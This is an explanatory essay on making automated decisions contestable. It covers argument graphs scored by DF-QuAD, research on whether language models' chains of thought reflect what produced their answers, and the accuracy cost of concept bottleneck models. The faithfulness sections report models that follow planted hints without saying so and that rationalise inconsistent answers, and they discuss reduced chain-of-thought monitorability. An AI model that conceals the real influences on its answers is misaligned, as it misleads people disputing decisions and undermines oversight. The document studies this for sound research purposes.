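Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a contestable system must be able to process challenges as well as explain its output. The challenger needs grounds for objecting, the two need a way to exchange explanations and objections, and the system needs a way to correct itself if an objection succeeds. Most explanation methods provide only a single explanation, with no chance to follow up.

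Their example is a bank with two rules. An applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed, and the bank lends only to people who are continuously employed. Suppose it refuses a woman who took parental leave. If the bank tells her only that "career breaks" counted against her, she knows which fact mattered but not how the bank used it. If it shows her both rules, she can object that the first treats parental leave as a gap in employment. The bank can then fix the rule by adding an exception.

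This position paper offers reasons and examples instead of a tested system. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that building a complete system would take considerable engineering.

### A graph of attacks and supports

Their proposed tool is computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments and the relations between them. A common form of argument graph has four parts:

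⟨*A*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, τ⟩

*A* is the set of arguments, including the claim to be decided. *R*⁻ lists which arguments attack which, and *R*⁺ lists which support which. τ gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before counting any attacks or support. An update rule computes each argument's final strength, starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and working towards the claim.

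One such rule is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, restate it in two steps. The first combines the strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ of all the attackers into one number:

*v*ₐ = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ)

The supporters' strengths combine in the same way into *v*ₛ, and a side with no arguments gets 0. The second step moves the base score, *v*₀, down or up:

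- if *v*ₐ ≥ *v*ₛ, strength = *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ)
- if *v*ₛ > *v*ₐ, strength = *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ)

Suppose the care agency used such a graph, with the claim "she qualifies for care at home" at a base score of 0.5. One argument attacks the claim with a strength of 0.8: she was up and dressed when the assessor arrived. Another supports it with a strength of 0.6: she needs help to wash. The claim's final strength is

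0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4

and the agency, which approves claims above 0.5, refuses her. Her daughter then adds that she had lifted her mother out of bed an hour before the visit. This attacks the assessor's argument with a strength of 0.5, which reduces it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The claim rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6

and the agency approves her. The assessor's observation was true, and the daughter did not dispute it. She disputed what the agency had inferred from it.

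### What an added argument is guaranteed to do

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, prove two properties of DF-QuAD for tree-shaped graphs. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The daughter's reply is pro because it attacks an attacker.

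- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

The guarantee covers only the direction in which a correction moves the output, so removing a false argument can still turn a right decision into a wrong one. Concept bottleneck models with leakage lack even this guarantee, because an accurate correction can move their output the wrong way.

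The properties also allow a successful attack to leave the claim's strength unchanged. If two arguments against the applicant each have a strength of 1, their combined strength is 1, and it stays at 1 after she completely refutes one of them. Freedman and colleagues note that another rule, the quadratic energy model, satisfies stricter versions of both properties, which require the claim's strength to change. That rule adds up the strengths on each side and changes the claim's strength only slightly when the totals are close.

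The choice of rule can decide a case. The table applies three rules to the care applicant's graph. The QuAD rule, a predecessor of DF-QuAD, computes the effect of the attackers and the effect of the supporters separately, then averages the two. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) sets out the QuAD rule in full.

| Update rule | Claim before the daughter's reply | Assessor's argument after it | Claim after it |
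|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| QuAD | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.499 |

Under quadratic energy, the reply changes the claim's strength, as the stricter properties require, but the agency still refuses her. QuAD has a different flaw. If the only argument is the assessor's, the claim's strength is 0.1, but adding a supporting argument with a strength of zero raises it to 0.3, because the rule starts averaging. DF-QuAD removes this jump, which is why the title of the 2016 paper includes "discontinuity-free".

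Freedman and colleagues found that the DF-QuAD and quadratic energy rules were about equally accurate overall. As with predictive multiplicity, a person's result can still depend on which rule the organisation chose. The organisation should at least choose the rule before it sees the cases.

### Writing the norms by hand

An argument can explain how a system reached a decision without showing that the decision was acceptable. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanations, which describe how a decision came about, from justifications, which give reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it. Justification in this sense concerns a single decision, not whether the model as a whole is fit for use.

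Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer built a prototype called Algocate (2021) around this distinction and applied it to credit decisions. In their framework, a bank defending a decision must cite a norm, meaning a standard for good decisions that is independent of the model, and give evidence that the norm applies to the case, so it can't just repeat what its model computed.

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to specify the norms fully in logic before the program can use them. A program can't apply the norm that borrowers should have "stable employment" until someone defines "stable", and a definition that omits parental leave leads to the same dispute as the bank's original rule. Lending has fairly definite criteria, but a social worker's duty to consider a family's whole situation would be much harder to write down.

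### Letting a language model write the arguments

Computational argumentation had long faced a similar obstacle. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, observe that it depended on hand-crafted knowledge bases and rules for each subject, and that language models can now produce the arguments from ordinary text. The system that Freedman and colleagues built in 2024, ArgLLM, does this to judge whether a claim is true:

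1. A prompt asks a language model for one short argument supporting the claim, and another prompt asks for one attacking it. The model can decline if it finds no convincing argument.
2. A further prompt asks how confident the model is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is valid and compelling. The answer becomes the argument's base score.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the program labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

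A deeper version also generates a supporter and an attacker for each of the two arguments. The third step doesn't use the language model in either version, so anyone can repeat the arithmetic and see the effect of changing the graph. In one test, the program wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the label to true.

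The claim needs a base score too. Freedman and colleagues either set it to a neutral 0.5 or asked the model how confident it was in the claim. The choice matters to anyone contesting the verdict. In their opening example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument with a strength of 0.85 and an attacking argument with a strength of 0.70, and its final score is 0.75. By the DF-QuAD formula, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the arguments added only about 0.04, and the graph contains no reason for the starting score.

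They tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. They tested an eighth model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. The table compares four methods for the two strongest models. "Direct" means asking the model whether the claim is true. The graphs have one argument on each side.

| Claims and model | Direct | Chain of thought | Graph, model scores the claim | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 |
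|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Multi-step general knowledge, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| Medical exam, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical exam, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought prompting. That is fair for the version in which the model scores the claim, since a gap of two or three points on 500 claims could be due to chance. But the neutral version was less accurate than direct questioning in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. When the claim starts with a neutral score and has one argument on each side, the verdict depends only on which argument gets the higher score, and these models were evidently not very good at scoring arguments. The better version's accuracy therefore comes partly from the model's score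 for the claim, which is given without a reason.

All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well write and score arguments better.

### Training the scores

Better argument scores can make the neutral version competitive. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) start every claim at 0.5, allow any number of arguments on each side, and give a verdict of "uncertain" when the claim's final strength is between one third and two thirds. They use claims with known answers to train a model to score the arguments so that DF-QuAD's result is closer to the right verdict.

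The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On 750 claims, it was right 63.5% of the time when asked directly and 58.5% when it wrote and scored arguments without training. The best trained scorer raised the accuracy of the argument method to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of a model trained to answer directly. On a harder set of real-world claims, the same scorer reached 46.0%, compared with 40.6% for the untrained argument method and 48.5% for the best direct method. These scores are averages over the three verdicts, so guessing would score about 33%. Training the model to write better arguments helped much less than training the scorer.

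The training rewards correct verdicts but doesn't require scores to reflect the quality of the arguments. To check whether they do, the researchers had GPT-5 write sets of arguments in descending order of quality and compared that order with the scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the untrained scorer reached 0.88, but the trained scorer that was right 67.7% of the time reached only 0.71. Adding penalties for misordered arguments and for inconsistent scores on paraphrases raised agreement to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the 750 claims to 58.4%. Accuracy on the harder set barely changed.

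This looks like another form of leakage. A score labelled "strength" may also encode other information that helps predict the verdict. An applicant who shows that an argument is weak would then be disputing only part of what its score represents.

The language model in the 2026 system also draws its arguments from its training, not from documents that a reader could check. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking each argument to the passage it came from. They describe two other recent systems that address invented arguments. ArgRAG builds its graph from evidence as well as claims, and MArgE combines arguments from several language models so that one model's mistake has less influence. In their medical example, a program uses a graph to recommend a drug because the symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the program recalculates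 the recommendation. Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether checking such a graph would take longer than working out the answer without it.

### Disputing a score, and piling up arguments

The verdict follows from the graph, but the care applicant may reasonably ask why the assessor's argument got 0.8. If a language model chose the number, there may be no good answer, because the model's explanation need not describe how it arrived at the score. The wording of the prompts can also affect the verdict. In a 2024 pilot test by Freedman and colleagues, one model's accuracy on the same 200 claims ranged from 56% to 77% across nine pairs of prompts for writing and scoring the arguments, with each claim's starting score set to a neutral 0.5.

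*Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) describes an alternative that calculates an argument's base score from the weights of its premises and the weight of the inference drawn from them. In the assessor's argument, the premise that the applicant was up and dressed is nearly certain, say 0.95. The inference that people who are up and dressed got up by themselves is weaker, say 0.6. If the rule multiplies the two, the argument's base score is 0.57 instead of 0.8, and the claim ends at about 0.52 even without the daughter's reply. Somebody still has to choose the weights, but the applicant can accept the premise and dispute the inference.

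DF-QuAD also gives an advantage to whoever submits the most arguments. Suppose the daughter has no reply to the assessor, but repeats in different words that her mother needs help to wash, and the second version also gets 0.6. The combined support rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, the claim rises from 0.40 to 0.52, and the agency approves the application without learning anything new. If she instead added seven arguments with a strength of 0.1 each, the agency would still approve it, by a narrower margin. An organisation could also submit many arguments against an applicant, and a language model can write them in seconds.

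Scoring paraphrases consistently does not solve this, because the rule would still count both. Counting only the strongest argument on each side would stop the repetition, but it would also discard independent reasons that should add up. Leofante and colleagues point to research on malicious participants in debates between software agents, which might help to detect deliberate abuse. Honest repetition is harder to handle. "She needs help to wash" and "she has fallen in the shower" could be one reason or two, and the claim's strength can't be calculated until somebody decides which.

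## Is a language model's written reasoning what produced its answer?

Unlike the verdict of an argument graph, a language model's answer does not follow from its written steps by a fixed rule, because the model can still use the original question.

Suppose the care agency gives the assessor's notes to a language model. The model writes that the applicant was up and dressed when the assessor arrived, that she can therefore get out of bed alone, and that she does not qualify. Her daughter proves that she cannot get out of bed alone. The agency corrects that statement and has the model finish again from that point. The correction mattered if the model now recommends approval. If it still recommends refusal, the refusal may have come from something missing from the written reasoning, such as a remark in the notes that a relative visits every day.

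The reasoning can therefore fail the applicant because the answer does not depend on it, or because it leaves out what decided the case. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, points out that these are different properties, and researchers test them differently. All the tests are indirect because nobody can yet read a large model's computation and compare it with the text. Researchers instead change something and observe how that affects the answer.

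### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must say what share of the whole population has at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers altered reasoning of this sort in four ways:

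1. They cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately.
2. They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.
3. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to find out whether the extra computing time was what helped.
4. They had a model reword it, to find out whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information.

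The dots did not improve accuracy and the rewording hardly reduced it, so neither computing time nor hidden phrasing explained why reasoning helped this model. Results of the first two tests varied widely by subject. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Reasoning raised the model's algebra score from 28% to 43%, while the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without it.

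The written steps therefore mattered least where the model could already answer without them. Larger models can answer without them more often, and on seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. If care decisions work the same way, routine refusals may be the hardest to overturn by refuting a written step, because the model would have refused anyway.

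If a model's answer stays the same after researchers plant a mistake in its reasoning, that does not prove the model didn't use the reasoning, since it may have corrected the mistake. The test also replaces true statements with false ones, while a person contesting a decision wants to correct a false statement, and a model might respond differently to a correction.

### Planting a hint

Editing shows whether an answer depends on the written lines, but not whether something important is missing from them. To find omissions, researchers plant an influence themselves:

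1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that suggested answers and similar cues swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tried six types of hint on two models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

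Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions. Models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. When the user's opinion had swayed them, models acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases, but when the hint appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, they acknowledged it in only 35.5%.

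A caseworker can give such a hint without meaning to. If she writes "this looks like a refusal to me, please check", her remark may lead the model to recommend refusal, while its written reasoning cites only the assessor's notes. The applicant would then dispute the notes instead of the remark that influenced the decision.

The rates are less precise than they look because they depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The increase from 25% in 2025 to almost 90% in 2026 does not establish progress over time, since the models and the judging both changed.

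What a person learns also depends on which text she gets. Reasoning models write their chain of thought first and then a separate answer for the user, which often includes a short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and a keyword search found references to the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 33% of the answers. The search counted any mention of the hint, even if the text didn't admit that the hint had decided the answer. Even by this generous measure, an applicant who received only the final explanation would usually have seen no sign of the hint.

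### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test is too strict because a few sentences cannot list everything that affects a computation spread over billions of parameters, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

One study reproduced an earlier, discouraging result in small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning that followed a hint did not mention it. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint. Further experiments suggested that a hint can act through the reasoning, for example by influencing which considerations the model writes down.

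The researchers also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for two others. With hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts made little difference. An applicant normally receives only one attempt, and a model with just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time.

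Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out an influence does not by itself make reasoning worthless, and refuting a step the reasoning does state may well change the answer. But whatever its cause, an omission harms a person contesting a decision, because she can't dispute an influence she doesn't know about. Their experiment suggests an easy precaution: run a disputed case several times and look for considerations that appear in only some of the runs.

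### Comparing answers that ought to agree

Researchers can also catch unreliable reasoning without planting anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions that cannot have the same answer. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

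Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By the same reasoning, it should have answered yes to the second, but in 126 of 200 attempts it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and answered no again. Each piece of reasoning looks plausible by itself, so a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing them.

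The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 leading models of the time and one that had not been trained to follow instructions. They counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, in a direction that matched a general lean towards yes or no. The share that qualified was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Changing the order of the names might also change which facts a model recalls, so some contradictions may have arisen that way rather than from the model justifying an answer it already favoured. But the models' internal activations showed signs of the lean before the reasoning began.

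The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a model can apply the same undisclosed consideration to both questions without contradicting itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on this test and badly on the hint test.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a more practical measure, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

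gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same answers. The conclusions held when Mayne and colleagues used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

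Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who disputed the principle would have been arguing against a rule the model did not apply consistently.

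The wider results give less support for hidden bias than this example does. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most often misleading about education and occupation. They were not misleading more often when the two people differed in sex, race or age. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, which is a more ordinary fault than hidden bias and probably harder for an applicant to spot.

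*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also tests explanations against what models do in altered cases, found reasoning that gave no false cause but left out important parts of the decision. Tools for inspecting a small reasoning model's internal values were no more helpful for predicting its behaviour than its transcript was. The written reasoning may still be the best evidence available, despite its gaps.

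### When the model needs the steps

Lanham and colleagues' algebra results may support a more optimistic view. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning is much more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. Xin summarised their argument and tested a simple version of it.

The model starts with the letters A, B, C and D in four numbered boxes and follows a list of swaps, writing down the contents after each one. Suppose the first swap gives B, A, C, D. The researcher changes this line to C, A, B, D, and the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4. A model that relies on the written line will get C, A, D, B, while one that keeps track in some other way will get B, A, D, C. The researcher knows every correct state, so can tell for certain whether the model used the changed line.

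The table gives results for the instruction-trained versions of Qwen3, an open-weight family. Pure guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Model size (parameters) | Right without written steps, two swaps | Right without written steps, four or more swaps | Followed the edited line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 23% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 46% | 5% | 91% |
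| 8 billion | 45% | 5% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 58% | 4% | nearly 100% |

No model could track four swaps without writing them down, and the more capable models almost always followed the written steps, even when those steps were wrong. The smallest model did badly largely because it could not keep track of the boxes at all. Larger models therefore relied more on the written steps in this test, but less in Lanham and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible because a larger model can answer more science questions from memory but still had to write down the swaps.

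This is good evidence that a chain of thought can determine an answer. How far it applies to decisions about people depends on the task. Recalculating a benefit over 26 fortnights, as the Robodebt cases required, resembles the boxes task because each result feeds into the next. Reading a page of notes and recommending approval or refusal is probably closer to the science questions. An agency can test this roughly by asking the model for its recommendation without any reasoning. If the answer is usually the same, the model did not need the steps, although it may still have used them.

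Models can also do more without written reasoning as they improve. Xin's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the leading systems can do far more before they write anything. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures a related property, which researchers call "monitorability", by changing a model's answer and checking whether someone who reads only the reasoning can detect the influence. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

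### Making the answer depend on the steps

Developers can try to stop a model from bypassing its written reasoning. One method splits a question into smaller ones, which the model answers separately and then combines. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that, when a reasoning step was corrupted, models changed their final answers most often if they had answered the sub-questions in isolation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead trains models so that the information they need from the question reaches the answer through the reasoning rather than directly. In the notation for staged models, both methods try to bring *y* = *h*(*x*, *c*) closer to *y* = *h*(*c*), but neither can guarantee it.

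Executing the reasoning as a program does give a guarantee, for part of the process. In a method that Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, which Lanham and colleagues describe, the language model translates the question into code and an ordinary interpreter runs the code to get the answer. For the care applicant, the model might write:

```
help_getting_up = 0
help_washing = 1
recent_fall = 1
points = 3*help_getting_up + 2*help_washing + recent_fall
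qualifies = (points >= 4)
```

The program gives her 3 points, so she does not qualify. If the agency changes the first value to 1, she has 6 points and qualifies. The interpreter computes the result from the program alone, without the assessor's notes, so the last two lines show exactly how the program reached its result. Anyone who disputes a value can change it and run the program again.

The program does not show why the first value was 0. The language model translated "up and dressed when I arrived" into "needs no help", and this translation is as open to error as any other reasoning. The model may also have misstated the rule. If the agency's policy requires only 3 points, the last line of the program is wrong, and the applicant qualifies without new evidence about her health. Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning after the fact may remain a problem in such methods. A model that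 already leaned towards refusal could choose values that lead to one, and the interpreter would correctly compute a refusal from them.

The agency can prevent some of this by writing the last two lines itself and asking the model for each of the first three values in a separate request that doesn't mention the rule. The system is then a concept bottleneck model, which is much easier to challenge than free prose but still can't use a fact missing from its list.

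Proof-checking software can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises by permitted steps, but it does not check whether the premises are true. If someone enters "the applicant gets up without help" as a premise, a valid proof that she does not qualify is no evidence that she gets up without help. Young adds that translating open-ended reasoning into symbols is not feasible.

### What users are allowed to read

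Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually read everything it writes before its answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show outside users only a summary of their newest models' reasoning. An organisation that builds a service on any of these models may pass on less, and a person who receives a decision letter may see no reasoning.

Davies and Bearman mention that developers have reasons to withhold the full text, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. Several developers have shared complete chains of thought under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Google DeepMind has indicated that it may grant access where a particular assessment justifies it. These arrangements are for safety evaluators and don't cover people who dispute a decision.

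Davies and Bearman also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models, and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures, while Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety reports. An agency choosing between their models therefore can't use the published figures to compare how reliable their reasoning is.

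Even an accurate summary of a model's reasoning is written after the fact, so correcting a sentence in it does not change the reasoning or the answer. The summary may also omit the line that mattered. The full text can also be unclear, because some models' reasoning drifts away from ordinary English. OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning in one recent report on a misbehaving agent.

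With the full text, the care agency could at least test the daughter's objection. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the agency would need to have the model finish the case perhaps 20 times from the original line and 20 times from the corrected one. If the model refuses the applicant 18 times with the original and 5 times with the correction, the line made a large difference. If it refuses her 18 times with the original and 17 times with the correction, the line made almost no difference, and a person needs to go back to the notes.

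## How much accuracy is lost by exposing the steps?

Suppose 100 applicants to the care agency have the same values for all three concepts, and 70 of them should get care. Any rule that uses only those values must treat all 100 alike, so it makes at least 30 mistakes even if every value is correct. The assessors' notes might contain details that distinguish the two groups, such as who lives alone, so an end-to-end model that reads the notes could make fewer mistakes.

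The list of concepts is then incomplete, meaning that knowing the concepts still leaves some uncertainty about the output (in information theory, *H*(*Y*|*C*) > 0). Almudévar and colleagues consider this typical of real tasks. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) call a gap in accuracy inevitable in such cases, because designers can rarely list everything that matters. But the size of the gap depends on what else the raw data contain. If nothing in the notes distinguishes the 30 applicants from the 70, an end-to-end model will make those 30 mistakes too.

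A model can lose accuracy even when its list of concepts is complete. *ReCAP* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosis from images, assumes that the true concepts contain everything the image reveals about the right label. It points out that the predicted concepts may still contain less, because the detector can discard relevant information. For example, a detector that reports only "no bone spur" drops any faint sign of one.

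The rule that combines the concepts may also be too simple. Suppose a family qualifies for an allowance when exactly one parent lives at home. The concepts "mother at home" and "father at home" are enough to decide every case, but no weighted sum of them can reproduce the allowance rule, because if either parent alone lifts the score above the threshold, both together lift it further. Debot and Marra use the same logical pattern to show that a model with a simple output rule may need extra information even when its concepts are sufficient. A more flexible output rule would solve the problem, but the family would find it harder to follow.

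### The loss on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck models with end-to-end networks on the same x-rays and photographs. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Model | Knee x-rays, typical error in grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
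| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| End-to-end, with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Exposing the steps did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. Radiologists use these same ten features to assign the grade, so the list probably leaves out little. On the bird task, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the end-to-end network's, and the two stricter training schemes had error rates more than 6 points higher.

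The bottleneck models also had an advantage over the ordinary end-to-end network because they were trained with concept labels. The network that predicted concepts as a side task had the same labels but didn't have to compute its output from the predicted concepts. Compared with that network, the joint model's lead on knees almost disappears, and its deficit on birds grows to 3.7 points.

Concept labels can make up for a shortage of other data. On knees, Koh and colleagues found that a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did as well as the end-to-end network trained on all of them. They also analysed a simplified case in which all the relationships are linear and the concepts are sufficient. Write *k* for the number of concepts, *d* for the number of input values, and σ²(*Y*) and σ²(*C*) for the amount of random noise in the outputs and the concepts. "Excess error"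 is the error above the unavoidable minimum. With a large training set,

excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of end-to-end model ≤ [(*k*/*d*)σ²(*Y*) + σ²(*C*)] / [σ²(*Y*) + σ²(*C*)]

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and outputs four times as noisy as the concepts, the right-hand side is (0.04 + 1) / 5, or about 0.21. The bottleneck's excess error would be at most about a fifth of the end-to-end model's. Its advantage is largest when a few clearly defined concepts summarise a large, messy input.

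A test on familiar data can also overstate the loss. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species appeared in its own type of scene during training, then changed the scenes for the test. The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so the bottleneck's concept detectors were trained on the same wing colour against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that other concepts or other changes might not give this benefit.

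### Larger and smaller gaps in newer models

More recent comparisons have found anything from a large loss of accuracy to none. Galliamov and colleagues measured accuracy on three image datasets, with and without their penalty on extra information in the concept values. The table shows their results for jointly trained bottlenecks and for one of the two versions of the penalty.

| Images | End-to-end | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with penalty |
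|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.9% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Other animals | 89.3% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Everyday objects | 86.6% | 79.7% | 86.0% |

The gap on birds is far larger than Koh and colleagues reported, because here the end-to-end network is about 9 points more accurate and the joint bottleneck about 9 points less accurate. An end-to-end model can use any visible difference between 200 similar species, while the bottleneck can use only the listed ones. On the objects, the penalty recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so part of that gap came from how the researchers trained the model rather than from the list of concepts.

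A better image encoder, the network that turns a picture into numbers before the concept stage, can also shrink the gap. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared bottlenecks with a plain classifier that used the same encoder directly. On a set of images in 100 categories, the bottleneck reached 82.3% accuracy with an older encoder, compared with 91.3% for the plain classifier. Training the bottleneck to imitate the plain classifier raised its accuracy to 85.5%. With the strongest encoder and a different model supplying the concept scores, the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the plain classifier 96.6%. On the harder task of recognising types of place, the bottleneck reached only 35.4% even with the imitation training, compared with 47.3% for the plain classifier.

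But high accuracy does not prove that a bottleneck uses its concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings of letters, and one common design still classified more than 85% of the images correctly. Both stages of that design only multiply and add, so a single matrix could replace them without using any concepts. If the first stage multiplies the encoder's numbers by a matrix *A* and the second multiplies the result by *B*, the model multiplies the original numbers by *BA*. When they put a non-linear step in the concept stage, irrelevant concepts cut accuracy by roughly 25 points. The change also made the model somewhat less accurate with relevant concepts, so they added the imitation training.

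*AnyBottle* (2026) reports a method that matches or exceeds the accuracy of its end-to-end "teacher" model on six image datasets, using few concepts and no human labels for them. The accuracy is encouraging, but a person contesting a decision also needs each concept to mean what its name implies, which is less clear without human labels.

Outside the standard benchmarks, *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) measured how much accuracy a bottleneck loses in a system that grades pain from sheep's faces. The system reduces each face to eight numbers from a veterinary pain scale and uses them to assign one of three grades. Its agreement with the correct grades was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models without the bottleneck scored 0.58 and 0.61. The scores varied by up to 0.08 between rounds of testing, so the exact loss is uncertain.

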